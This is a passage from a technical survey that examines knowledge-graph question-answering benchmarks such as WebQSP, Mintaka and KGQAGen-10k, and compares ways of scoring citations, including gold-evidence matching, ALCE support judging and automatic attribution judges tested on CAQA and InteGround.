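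This structure also affects the hop count. The chain from Meg Griffin to Mila Kunis has two triples, but together they record one casting decision, which a Wikipedia article could state in one sentence. Some of WebQSP's two-hop questions may therefore require no more reasoning than its one-hop questions.

Comparing triples exactly can be unfair to a system that takes another route. The 2015 paper has a query for a similar question that starts from the series instead of the character:

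- (Family Guy, cast, y)
- (y, actor, x)
- (y, character, Meg Griffin)

For Kunis, only the actor triple matches one of the four above, which gives a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/4. But the other two triples state facts from those four in the opposite direction. If the scorer treats a triple and its reverse as the same fact, precision rises to 1 and recall to 3/4, and the only missing fact is that the role was a voice role.

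The question in the 2015 paper is who *first* voiced Meg, and the answer is Chabert because she started earlier. Checking this requires both actors' start dates, so Kunis's start date is part of the evidence for Chabert. No triple records that Chabert was first. The query compares the dates to find the answer, much like an "operation" in StrategyQA.

Even with a single knowledge graph, the recorded query may be only one of several good ones. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (2023) describes moving WebQSP from Freebase to Wikidata. A Wikidata query can find an author's books by looking for books that name the person as author or by looking in the person's list of notable works. The researchers chose the first because lists of notable works are often incomplete or missing. A system that cited a notable-work triple for a particular book would still have given good evidence. The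 Wikidata version also lost 9% of the questions, including all those about countries' trade partners, which Wikidata didn't cover.

### How many WebQSP items are correct?

The query is good evidence only if the question makes sense and the answer is right. To check their method, Yih and colleagues had one expert write queries for 50 sampled questions, and 94% of the queries produced a completely accurate set of answers. The original crowd workers' answers were completely accurate for only 66% of these questions. The expert took 21 seconds per question to write a query, compared with 82 seconds to look up the answers on the Freebase website.

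A much later check gave a far worse result. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected samples from 16 question-answering datasets based on knowledge graphs. They judged 52 of 100 randomly chosen WebQSP test items correct. Their examples show several kinds of fault:

| Fault | Question | Recorded answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis? | 2005 | The answer is a year, not a place |
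| Wrong | When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? | 1984 | This is when he first joined |
| Outdated | Who is the president of Peru now? | Ollanta Humala | His term ended in 2016 |
| Outdated | Who is Khloe Kardashian's husband? | Lamar Odom | They divorced in 2016 |
| Ambiguous | What does George Wilson do for a living? | One occupation is expected | Several real and fictional people have this name |
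| Ambiguous | What was the book written by Charles Darwin? | A list of 153 entries, 94 of them different | He wrote many books |

With 52 correct items in a sample of only 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the share for the whole test set is probably between 42% and 62%. The 2016 figure comes from an even smaller sample of 50 questions, but a reasonable range for it is about 84% to 98%. Chance alone therefore can't explain the difference.

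The two checks measured different things, though. In 2016, an expert created new labels, and a label counted as correct if it produced a completely accurate set of answers. This tested how well the method worked when applied carefully, not the quality of the finished dataset. In 2025, two reviewers examined items from the finished dataset and also checked whether each question was clear and appropriate and whether the query matched it. They flagged questions that were too vague, trivial or impossible to answer.

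An item that was correct in 2016 could also fail in 2025 because the facts had changed. Humala, for example, was still president of Peru when Yih and colleagues took their data from Freebase. The 52% doesn't separate outdated answers from wrong answers or poor questions, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to age.

Some of the audit's figures are inconsistent. It reports the correctness of MetaQA, a set of questions about films, as 20% in one place and 25% in another. It also reports 98.67% for a sample of 60 FreeBaseQA items, which isn't possible with 60 items. These errors don't concern WebQSP, and the examples above are convincing, but they are a reason not to treat the audit's percentages as precise.

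The faults also differ in how much they matter for a test of grounding. The Humala item, like the outdated answers in Natural Questions, still works if the system receives the old source, here the 2015 version of Freebase. No evidence can fix the Murray item, because its answer is a year and the question asks for a place. The George Wilson question might still be usable if the researchers used the topic entity to tell the system which Wilson it is about.

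This affects how to interpret high scores on WebQSP. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, list a system that gave at least one recorded answer to 92.2% of the questions. If only about half of the items are correct by the audit's standard, the system must have reproduced many answers that the auditors would reject. It could have done so by reading old facts accurately from the graph or by learning patterns in the dataset from the training questions, and the score doesn't show which.

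### Mintaka's questions

Mintaka avoids some of WebQSP's problems because crowd workers wrote its questions specifically for the dataset and supplied the answers themselves. Sen and colleagues asked workers in the United States for questions on eight topics: films, music, sports, books, geography, politics, video games and history. For each topic, they collected 250 questions of each of eight complex types and 500 generic questions, which made 20,000 questions in all. Professional translators then put the questions into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, so researchers can compare a system's performance on the same questions in nine languages.

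The examples below are from Mintaka. The last column lists what a full citation would have to cover, which Mintaka does not record.

| Type | Question | Answer | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | How many astronauts have been elected to Congress? | 4 | The career and election of each person, and a reason to think there are no others |
| Comparative | Is Mont Blanc taller than Mount Rainier? | Yes | Both heights |
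| Superlative | Who was the youngest tribute in the Hunger Games? | Rue | The ages of all the tributes |
| Ordinal | Who was the last Ptolemaic ruler of Egypt? | Cleopatra | The rulers and their dates |
| Multi-hop | Who was the quarterback of the team that won Super Bowl 50? | Peyton Manning | The winning team and its quarterback at the time |
| Intersection | Which movie was directed by Denis Villeneuve and stars Timothee Chalamet? | Dune | The film's director and cast |
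| Difference | Which Mario Kart game did Yoshi not appear in? | Mario Kart Live: Home Circuit | The games in the series and the characters in each |
| Yes or no | Has Lady Gaga ever made a song with Ariana Grande? | Yes | One song by both singers |
| Generic | Where was Michael Phelps born? | Baltimore, Maryland | His place of birth |

The difference question is particularly hard to support from a knowledge graph. The answer depends on Yoshi's absence from one game, but a graph normally lists only the characters that appear. If Wikidata has no triple connecting Yoshi to the game, either Yoshi isn't in it or nobody has recorded that he is. Count and superlative questions have a similar problem, since one missing astronaut or tribute could change the answer.

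### Linked entities

After the questions were finished, other workers linked the people, places and works in the questions to Wikidata. Two workers independently linked the entities in each answer, and a third did so if they disagreed. This settled 97% of the cases, and the researchers checked the rest. Entities in the questions were harder to link, and for those that hadn't come up before, agreement was only 78% even after three workers. The researchers settled the remainder.

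For some questions, workers gave a little more than the answer. For a superlative, they also gave the value that makes the answer the largest or smallest, such as 2,341 miles for the Missouri River. For a count, they also listed the things they had counted, but they needed to name only five. Someone who answered that 23 cities had hosted the Summer Olympics could leave out 18 of them. These additions can help a researcher check a citation, but they don't identify the facts that establish the answer.

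Sen and colleagues don't guarantee that Wikidata contains the facts needed for every Mintaka question. They didn't know the correct paths, so they could measure only whether any path connected an entity in the question to an entity in the answer. Among questions with linked entities, 62% had such a path within one hop and 97% within two hops. They describe this measure as an upper limit on how many questions a system could answer from Wikidata.

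### Why a path may not be the reason

The limit is loose, because two entities can be connected in ways unrelated to the question. For example, the answer to "Which member of the Red Hot Chili Peppers appeared in Point Break?" is Anthony Kiedis. A triple for his membership in the band connects the question to the answer in one hop, but the same relation leads to every other member. A full citation also needs a triple showing that Kiedis appeared in the film.

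Sen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested Rigel, a system that answers questions by following relations in Wikidata. When asked for the second Marvel Cinematic Universe film in chronological order, Rigel found a path to all the Marvel films, including the right one, but couldn't sort them by date. A check for a connecting path would succeed here, even though the path doesn't show which film is second.

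The connecting path can also be the wrong one. Cattaneo and colleagues give an example from GTSQA, their set of 32,099 questions with recorded Wikidata triples. The question asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, and the answer is "saint". The right path goes from Gregory to a child, then to a grandchild, St. Husik I, and then to the grandchild's status. But Gregory is a saint too, so Wikidata also has a one-hop path from Gregory to "saint". A system that cited that path would give the right answer but support it with a fact about Gregory instead of his grandchild.

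This becomes more common as questions get longer. On GTSQA's four-hop questions, only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths belonged to the recorded evidence, and the shortest paths missed more than 72% of the recorded triples. Mintaka's questions probably need fewer hops, so these figures would overstate the problem there. Still, only 20% of Mintaka's questions are generic, while 62% of the questions with linked entities have a one-hop connection, so many of these connections must belong to questions that ask for more than one simple lookup.

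A path shorter than the recorded one can still be correct. For a question about which country contains the region around Nieuw-Weerdinge, a Dutch village, GTSQA records a path through the municipality of Emmen. Wikidata also links the village directly to the Netherlands, and that triple answers the question just as well. Rejecting every shortcut would therefore be unfair, but a scoring rule that accepted every connection would pass the citation about Gregory.

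Mintaka alone can't settle such cases. It lets a researcher check whether the answer is correct and whether a cited triple mentions the right entities, but the irrelevant triple in the Kiedis example would pass both checks. To score citations, someone has to write a query for each question, or have people or an entailment judge decide whether the cited facts support the answer. (How far such judges can be trusted is a separate question.)

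Correct answers are also weak evidence that a system used the graph. Sen and colleagues tested eight systems on Mintaka's English questions in 2022. The best, a language model with no access to Wikidata or any other source, answered 38% correctly. The best of the three systems that used the graph answered 20% correctly, partly because these systems could only give entities as answers. Cattaneo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 79.1% of Mintaka questions correctly without a source, and that adding triples from a search of Wikidata raised this to at most 86.1%. They could report only answer scores for Mintaka because it has no recorded evidence, but on GTSQA they could also measure how many of the right triples each system found.

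### Generated questions with recorded triples

Zhang and colleagues responded to their audit by building KGQAGen-10k, a dataset of 10,787 questions based on Wikidata. A language model wrote the questions and recorded the triples that support each answer.

The process starts with one of 16,000 entities from a list of important Wikipedia articles. A program samples about 15 of its neighbors in Wikidata and gives the resulting triples to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model decides whether these are enough for a clear question that needs at least two hops. If they aren't, it names entities to explore further, and the program adds some of their neighbors. Once the model has enough triples, it writes a question, the answers, a SPARQL query and a minimal set of supporting triples.

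One example in the model's instructions is a question about an astronomical journal published by EDP Sciences, edited by Thierry Forveille, and founded as the successor to *Zeitschrift für Astrophysik*. The answer is *Astronomy and Astrophysics*, and the evidence is one triple for each condition. A researcher can compare these triples with a system's citations without the conversion that WebQSP requires.

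The program then runs the query on Wikidata and compares the results with the model's answers. If they differ, a smaller model gets up to three attempts to correct the query, and the program discards the question if none succeeds. About 70% of the 15,451 generated questions passed. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of these by hand and judged 289 correct, or 96.3%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

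Of the 11 faulty items, seven had an invented relationship or an incomplete answer. One asked which architect of Costa Rica's national stadium had also won several general elections, but the recorded answer was a politician who had not designed it. Two questions contained their own answers, and two repeated mistakes from Wikidata. The reviewers also made at least one mistake. They rightly rejected a question about which owner of the Shroud of Turin was a dynastic house, because the answers included individual people, but their explanation wrongly describes the House of Savoy as an individual too.

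It is unclear how strict the automatic check was. In the main description, the query's results must match the model's answers exactly, but in the discussion of errors, they only need to overlap. Under the looser rule, an answer list could include extra names or leave some out and still pass. Under either rule, the program doesn't check that the supporting triples, which come from Wikidata, are sufficient or that the query uses the same ones.

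Cattaneo and colleagues found that 9.4% of the test questions contain their own answers, a weakness that the 96% also does not reflect. At that rate, the 300 questions that Zhang and colleagues checked should include about 28 such questions, but they listed only two as faulty. They probably accepted most of the others because the recorded answer was true. Including such questions is a serious fault in a test of grounding, because a system could copy the answer from the question and then look for a triple to cite.

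Cattaneo and colleagues also found that the starting entity was one of the answers in 70.8% of the test questions. The graph-search systems in Zhang and colleagues' experiments started from that entity, so they often started at a correct answer.

The recorded triples appear to contain most of what is needed to answer the questions. Given only the question, GPT-4o's top answer was correct for 57.5% of the test questions, and this rose to 92.2% when it also received the supporting triples. (Another model accepted answers that differed only in wording.) The remaining 7.8% could have faulty evidence, or GPT-4o may have misread good evidence. To try to rule out faulty evidence, GTSQA includes a test question only if a model given the recorded triples answered it correctly twice in a row. This check removed only eight of 1,630 questions.

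Some researchers have already switched benchmarks. *UltRAG* (2026) leaves out WebQSP because of the audit and uses KGQAGen-10k and GTSQA instead. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) measures the share of GTSQA's supporting triples that a system retrieves, and uses WebQSP only to test whether training on Wikidata carries over to Freebase. *HiddenPathQA* (2026) also records a reasoning path through Wikidata for each question.

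The questions that come with these records are worded less naturally. Mintaka's English questions average 10.2 words, while most of those in KGQAGen-10k have 16 to 30 and about a third have more than 30. Someone asking who edits a journal would be unlikely to identify it by its publisher and the title it replaced. Results on such questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well a system supports its answers to the short, loosely worded questions in WebQSP, which people typed into Google.

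## How are citations scored, and when do the scores disagree?

Researchers score citations in two main ways. Matching compares the cited items with a benchmark's gold evidence. Support judging uses an entailment judge, rather than the gold evidence, to decide whether the cited text supports the statement. The same citations can score well by one method and badly by the other.

### Matching against the gold evidence

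Let G be the set of gold items for a question and C the set of items that a model cites. Depending on the benchmark, an item may be a page, a paragraph, a sentence or a triple. The main scores are:

- precision = number of items in both C and G ÷ number of items in C
- recall = number of items in both C and G ÷ number of items in G
- F1 = the harmonic mean of the two, as in HotpotQA

Exact match is stricter and gives a point only if C and G are identical.

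A model could get perfect recall by citing everything it received. To prevent this, Buchmann and Gurevych count only the first k citations, where k is the number of gold items plus one. A model can therefore include one unnecessary citation and still get perfect recall.

### Judging support

Many later support metrics build on ALCE, the 2023 benchmark from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as a statement, and a model may cite up to three 100-word passages for each one. To score support, it uses a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

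A statement's citation recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support all of it, and 0 otherwise. An answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

Citation precision applies to each citation separately. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- the cited passage does not support the statement on its own
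- the statement's other citations still support it without this passage

If two passages each support the whole statement, both count as precise. The rule is meant to allow more than the minimum number of citations, since people often cite several sources for an important claim.

Bohnet and colleagues used an automatic form of the "according to" test, in which a model replaces the human reader. The model receives the question, the answer and one cited paragraph, and estimates the probability that the paragraph supports the answer. A probability of at least 0.5 counts as support. *RARR* (2022), a system that researches and revises a model's text, deals with longer passages, so it splits the text into sentences and has a model rewrite each one to make sense on its own before it is scored.

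Some researchers define recall and precision differently. *WebCiteS* (2024), a benchmark of summaries of Chinese web pages, defines recall as a share of citations rather than statements. Others score recall as 0.5 when a statement is partially supported, and count a citation as precise if it contains anything relevant to the statement.

### The Kinshasa example

Buchmann and Gurevych's question about the coup in the Congo's capital has two gold documents. One names Kinshasa as the capital, and the other dates the coup. The model might also receive a document that also names Kinshasa as the capital but isn't part of the gold evidence.

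The model answers "28 March 2004", so the full statement is that the coup in the country's capital took place on that date. The table shows the scores for four possible sets of citations, assuming a strict judge that relies only on the documents.

| Documents cited | Matching precision | Matching recall | Matching F1 | ALCE precision | ALCE recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and coup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
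| Coup only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Coup and duplicate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |

With the coup document and the duplicate, a reader can check the whole answer, and support judging accepts these citations. Matching gives them a lower F1 than the coup document alone, even though citing only that document would leave the reader without a source for the capital.

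The positions reverse when the model cites all three documents. Matching counts only the duplicate as wrong. The ALCE rule counts both the capital document and its duplicate as irrelevant because each can replace the other. Only the coup document counts as precise, even though the statement also needs one of the other two.

The ALCE paper acknowledges this flaw, which arises when a passage supports only part of a statement. It describes an alternative, used by human raters in earlier work, that would count all three citations as precise. The alternative requires a judge that can recognize partial support, and the paper reports finding no model that did this well enough. In its comparison with human ratings, people disagreed with about a third of the citations that the rule had marked as irrelevant. The flaw matters especially for multi-hop questions, because each document usually supports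 only part of the answer.

The scores also depend on how much background knowledge the judge uses. *ExpertQA* (2023) reports that entailment models need to find every part of a claim in the evidence, whereas people draw more on what they already know. A judge that uses the background knowledge that Kinshasa is the capital might accept the coup document alone and give it a perfect score. If the model cited both documents, the same judge would then find the capital document irrelevant, and precision would fall to 0.5 even though the model had given the complete evidence.

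### Right citations for wrong answers

Neither method checks whether the answer is correct. If the model answers "1960" but cites both gold documents, it gets a perfect matching score. A strict judge would reject that answer, but it would accept a true and well-sourced sentence that doesn't answer the question.

The ALCE paper tested a simple baseline that uses the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cites that result as the source. On ASQA, a long-answer dataset built from ambiguous questions in Natural Questions, this baseline scored 98.7 out of 100 for both citation precision and recall. But its answers contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's ordinary answers. ALCE therefore reports correctness alongside citation quality.

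### Filtered recall

Buchmann and Gurevych instead use correctness to decide which citations to score. Let A be the set of questions that a model answered correctly. Then:

- recall@k for one question = number of gold items among the first k citations ÷ number of gold items
- filtered recall@k = sum of recall@k over the questions in A ÷ number of questions in A

For MuSiQue, an answer counts as correct if its word-overlap F1 with the recorded answer is above 0.7. In the Kinshasa example, "March 2004" would score 0.8 and pass, but "2004" would score 0.5 and fail. With two gold documents, k is 3. The table's four sets of citations would score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so filtered recall still gives no credit for the duplicate.

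The filter therefore keeps response failure out of the citation score. The answer "1960" is excluded from the score whatever the model cites, while "28 March 2004" still loses points if the model doesn't cite the capital document.

The disadvantage of scoring citations only on correctly answered questions is that each model is scored on a different set of questions. Suppose two models both have a citation recall of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. One answers only the easy questions correctly, so its filtered recall is 0.9. The other also answers an equal number of hard questions correctly, so its filtered recall is 0.75. The model that answers more questions correctly then appears worse at citing.

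Small samples can add to the problem. In Buchmann and Gurevych's results for MuSiQue, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had a filtered recall of 50.0%, compared with 40.9% for one with 1.7 billion. But the smaller model answered only 1.1% of the questions correctly, or about 27 of 2,417, while the larger one answered 29.7%. Across all questions, their recall was almost the same, at 30.5% and 31.8%.

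Buchmann and Gurevych also report ordinary recall and the share of questions answered correctly, which makes such cases easy to spot. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered correctly. But if one model were very weak, few questions would remain, and they would probably be the easiest.

### The size of the cited unit

A score also depends on whether citations are matched by sentence, paragraph or page. A model that cites the sentence next to the gold one gets no credit at the sentence level but full credit at the paragraph or page level. People also have trouble agreeing on small units, as the disagreements among StrategyQA's workers showed.

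Some metrics give partial credit when a citation partly matches the gold text. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) reduces precision if the model cites too much text, and recall if it cites too little. A citation that contains all the gold text but is twice as long has a precision of 0.5.

Citing triples leaves less room for error than citing paragraphs. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (2023) counts a cited triple as correct only if its subject, relation and object all match a triple that the model received. To count toward precision and recall, the triple must also belong to the minimum set of facts needed to answer the question. A model that cites the right person and film but the wrong relation therefore gets no credit, although a cited paragraph about the film might have covered the fact.

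The size of the cited unit also affects judgments of support. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 585 questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA. The models received the complete document, divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and could cite only whole chunks. To keep larger chunks from gaining an advantage by containing more text, the researchers compared only statements with similar amounts of cited text.

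In 16 comparisons across models and amounts of text, the smallest chunks never gave the best citation F1, while chunks of four or eight sentences were best in 12. For Llama-70B on HotpotQA, F1 was 0.315 with two-sentence chunks, 0.602 with four sentences, 0.565 with eight and 0.459 with 16. These figures come from statements for which the model cited 16 to 31 sentences, far more than the few usually marked as evidence in HotpotQA, so they may not apply to more typical answers.

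Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because the judge counts a chunk as precise if any of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites 16 consecutive sentences, four of which are relevant. Precision is 0.25 if each sentence is a separate chunk but 1 if all 16 form one chunk, even though the reader gets the same text.

Wang and colleagues reply that this leniency can't affect recall, because the judge reads all the cited text together. Recall fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that very large chunks make it harder for models to cite well, but weaker evidence that medium chunks are better than single sentences, because the small chunks scored badly mainly on precision, which the leniency can affect.

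The size of the chunks a benchmark uses for citations can change which model scores best. Among statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, Llama-8B had a citation F1 of 0.536 with two-sentence chunks, ahead of Llama-70B at 0.398 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.393. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than Llama-8B. Answer accuracy hardly changed with chunk size, so a test that measured only answers would not have shown this change in ranking.

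### When the gold evidence is incomplete

The duplicate in the Kinshasa example is a false error, meaning a citation that supports the answer but counts as wrong because nobody recorded it. Bohnet and colleagues raised this problem with Natural Questions. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such errors are in two other benchmarks, MMLongBench-Doc and MMDocRAG. Both use long documents with charts and tables, and these documents often repeat a fact. For example, a report may show a number in a chart and state it again in the text and the summary.

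Anthropic's model Claude searched for copies of the facts needed to answer 420 questions, and two people independently checked 60 of the questions. In the MMLongBench-Doc test sample, 19.5% of the questions had a copy outside the gold evidence. In MMDocRAG, where a model chooses its citations from a list of 15 passages and images, 28.1% had an item outside the gold evidence that established a needed fact. The reviewers found copies that Claude had missed, so the true share may be about a third in both benchmarks. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 15 questions per benchmark that Claude had labeled as having no copies.

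Yuan and colleagues then rescored the published outputs of 91 systems on 200 MMDocRAG questions. Of the citations that had counted as wrong, 11.4% were exact copies of a gold fact. The errors in recall were larger. Of the gold items that systems had supposedly missed, 29.3% contained only facts that the systems had supported with another source. A further 31.0% stated none of the required facts. (A table's caption is one example of such an item.)

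The second group shows that gold evidence can also be redundant. In 45.9% of the questions, some gold items repeated each other. A system that cited only one of these items lost recall for omitting the others, while a system that cited everything did not. Yuan and colleagues corrected for this by giving credit for a gold item if the system had cited other items that established the same facts. Under this rule, citing the coup document and the duplicate would earn full marks in the Kinshasa example.

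The correction raised the average F1 from 0.533 to 0.601. It also changed the rankings, because incomplete gold evidence lowers some systems' scores more than others. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained specifically for the benchmark rose from 20th to 4th. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, the correction reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs.

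The rates for the six question-answering benchmarks may be quite different. A model that chooses from MuSiQue's 20 paragraphs probably has fewer unmarked copies to cite than one reading a financial report. A system that can cite any page in Wikipedia may have more.

Finding the missing copies automatically is hard. Yuan and colleagues tried accepting any item that contained the right numbers or phrases, but only 21% of the matches established the fact. A number such as "41%" can appear in a document many times with different meanings.

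A judge can also compare the model's sources with the gold evidence. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a judge decides whether the retrieved passages cover the main content of each gold item. The duplicate could then replace the capital document. Unlike ordinary support judging, this method also gives no credit for well-sourced sentences that are irrelevant to the question. But it still undervalues a different line of reasoning, as in the StrategyQA example about New Mexico's primaries.

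### MCiteBench

Few benchmarks report matching and support scores for the same outputs. *MCITEBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both for 3,000 questions about machine-learning papers. For each question, a model received five items from a paper, such as text, figures or tables, and had to cite the ones that supported its answer.

Two-thirds of the questions ask for an explanation. The researchers took these from peer reviews, and the gold evidence is what each paper's authors cited in their replies. The rest are "locating" questions, which ask for a specific detail, such as which of two models performed better.

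The researchers measured support by having GPT-4o judge each sentence against its citations, with half credit for partial support. They measured matching by pooling all the citations in an answer and comparing them with the gold evidence. The table gives the results for two of the 11 models tested.

| Model and type of question | Support F1 | Matching F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanation with one gold item | 84.2 | 56.8 | 24.5 |
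| GPT-4o, explanation with several gold items | 89.2 | 67.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o, locating | 91.5 | 85.7 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, explanation with one gold item | 53.6 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, explanation with several gold items | 64.7 | 50.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, locating | 58.8 | 68.9 | 61.5 |

On explanation questions with one gold item, GPT-4o scored 27 points higher for support than for matching. It had by far the best support score of the 11 models, but it came fifth for exact match, behind a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters. (GPT-4o was judging its own answers here, but another judge ranked the models in the same order on a sample of 90 questions.)

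Long answers can score lower on matching than on support even when every citation is good. Suppose an answer has three sentences, each citing a different source that fully supports it, and only one of those sources is the gold item. Support F1 is 1. Matching precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so matching F1 is 0.5, and exact match is 0.

Hu and colleagues take the low exact-match scores as a sign that models struggle to cite evidence directly relevant to the question. This is plausible, since a model may add well-sourced sentences that aren't relevant to the question. But the gold evidence includes only what a paper's authors chose to mention in their reply, and the distractors are random items from the same paper, some of which may contain the same result or another good reason for the answer. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the gap comes from unnecessary citations and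 how much from incomplete gold evidence.

On locating questions, seven of the 11 models scored higher for matching than for support. They often cited the right item, but the judge didn't rate it as supporting what they had written. Qwen2-VL-72B scored about 90% for accuracy on these questions but only 58.8 for support, so wrong answers can't be the main reason, at least for that model. One possible reason is that the judge's instructions mention the statement and the source but not the question. If a model answers with just a number or a name, the judge may not have enough context to determine what the source is supposed to support.

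## How reliable are the automatic judges of citations?

A support score is only as reliable as the judge that produces it, but researchers often need such a judge when gold evidence is missing, as in Mintaka, or incomplete, as in Natural Questions.

To test a judge, researchers need citations whose correct label they already know. Most early tests used human labels and covered only whether a source supports a statement. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports that on one of these tests, AttributionBench (2024), even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached an F1 of only about 80 out of 100.

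### How CAQA makes citations with known labels

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, used a knowledge graph to create labels without annotators. Their benchmark, CAQA, has 161,174 examples, including 23,963 for testing. It draws on WebQSP and on GrailQA, another set of questions with recorded Freebase queries.

The researchers started from the Freebase triples that establish an answer, often after extending the query to make the question more complex. They then edited the triples, and the type of edit determined the label. ChatGPT turned the edited triples into ordinary text. A judge sees the question, a full-sentence answer and the cited text, and must infer the label.

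One question asks for the official languages of the politician Mohammad Najibullah's country, and the answer is Pashto and Dari. In the table below, the supportive version comes from the paper, and the other rows are examples of what the paper's editing rules could produce.

| Label | Edit | What the cited text would say |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | None | Najibullah was president of Afghanistan, whose official languages are Pashto and Dari |
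| Partially supportive | Delete a triple | Afghanistan's official languages are Pashto and Dari |
| Contradictory | Replace the answer with something of the same type | Najibullah was president of Afghanistan, whose official languages are Uzbek and Turkmen |
| Irrelevant | Use other triples that share only the starting entity | Najibullah studied at Kabul University, which is in Kabul |

The instructions to the judges call the second label "insufficient". CAQA also sorts its examples by how the facts combine:

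- single: one citation is enough
- union: separate citations each support part of the answer, such as two universities that Rick Scott attended
- intersection: several facts point to the same answer, such as the designer of both the Macintosh 128K and the NeXT computer
- concatenation: the facts form a chain, as in the Najibullah example

The steps that produce the labels can introduce errors. Two annotators checked 100 of ChatGPT's texts, and one judged that 92 stated all the triples correctly, the other 95. The paper's intersection example seems faulty. The answer is Steve Jobs, but the first citation names Jerry Manock as the Macintosh's designer, and the second states only that former Apple employees followed Jobs to NeXT. Union questions can also merge different people, because the method looks for other entities with the same name. For example, one combines the birthplaces of two men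 called Rick Scott. CAQA may also inherit WebQSP's label errors, since a query that doesn't fit its question would produce a citation wrongly labelled "supportive".

Hu and colleagues compared the automatic labels with their own judgments on a sample of test examples. The judges' scores against the two sets of labels correlated at 0.97. This is good evidence that either set would rank the judges similarly, but it doesn't show how often the labels match. They also kept only the annotations on which all three annotators agreed, which would remove many of the hardest cases. The annotators disagreed most about partially supportive and contradictory citations.

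Buchmann and Gurevych also point out the limitation that CAQA assumes the answer appears word for word in the evidence. It therefore can't show how well judges handle answers that a reader has to infer, such as StrategyQA's.

### How 25 judges did on CAQA

Of the 25 judges, 23 were general language models and two were models built to check attribution. One of those two, AutoIS, is the entailment model TRUE, which ALCE also uses. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of the judges.

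| Judge | Supportive | Partially supportive | Contradictory | Irrelevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructions only | 77.1 | 45.6 | 74.5 | 47.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, with one example per label | 79.4 | 52.0 | 72.8 | 65.3 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions only | 68.8 | 16.8 | 54.7 | 60.9 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on CAQA | 94.6 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 93.4 | 94.1 |

Without training on CAQA, the judges had the most trouble with partial support, which they often labeled as full support. This is a serious weakness because partial support is the most common fault in practice. When Hu and colleagues reviewed 234 answers from a citing system, 24.8% had partially supportive citations, about twice as many as had irrelevant or contradictory ones.

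Words shared by the question and the source misled many judges. For example, if a question asks about a video game's soundtrack, a judge may accept a source that names the game's designer, because both texts mention the game.

GPT-4, given one example per label, scored 74.5 on single citations but only 55.9 on unions, 49.2 on concatenations and 47.3 on intersections. Some of this gap may come from the mix of labels. CAQA's rules don't create partially supportive versions of questions based on a single triple, so that label, the hardest, should be concentrated in the other groups. Llama 3.1 70B did about equally well on single citations, intersections and concatenations, and slightly worse on unions.

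Splitting an answer into separate facts helped with some of these structures. When GPT-4o judged each fact on its own and then combined the verdicts, its score rose from 44.9 to 61.7 on intersections and from 52.9 to 68.8 on unions. Its score didn't improve on concatenations, where the facts depend on one another.

Training on CAQA raised most models' scores above 90, but much of this gain did not carry over to real answers. After training, Vicuna 13B scored 93 on CAQA but only 38 on 215 hand-labeled examples from ALCE, where AttrScore, a Vicuna-based judge trained on other data, scored 36. Vicuna 13B seems to have learned mainly how CAQA's faulty citations differ from its good ones.

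The trained models also became too strict. In 200 partially supportive examples, people judged that the citations supported 58% of the individual facts, compared with 84% for GPT-4 and 18% or 19% for three models trained on CAQA.

### When some of the evidence is missing

*InteGround* tests judges directly on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It takes 500 questions from each dataset, all needing at least three pieces of evidence, and uses a language model to turn each question and answer into a claim. A judge must then decide whether a set of evidence supports the claim, which guessing would get right half the time. Some sets are complete, some have distractors added, some lack one or more gold items, and some are uninformative.

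| Judge | HotpotQA, complete | HotpotQA, incomplete | MuSiQue, complete | MuSiQue, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 74.8% | 48.0% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 95.0% | 31.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 84.0% |
| Specialized entailment model | 82.2% | 90.2% | 47.6% | 94.8% |

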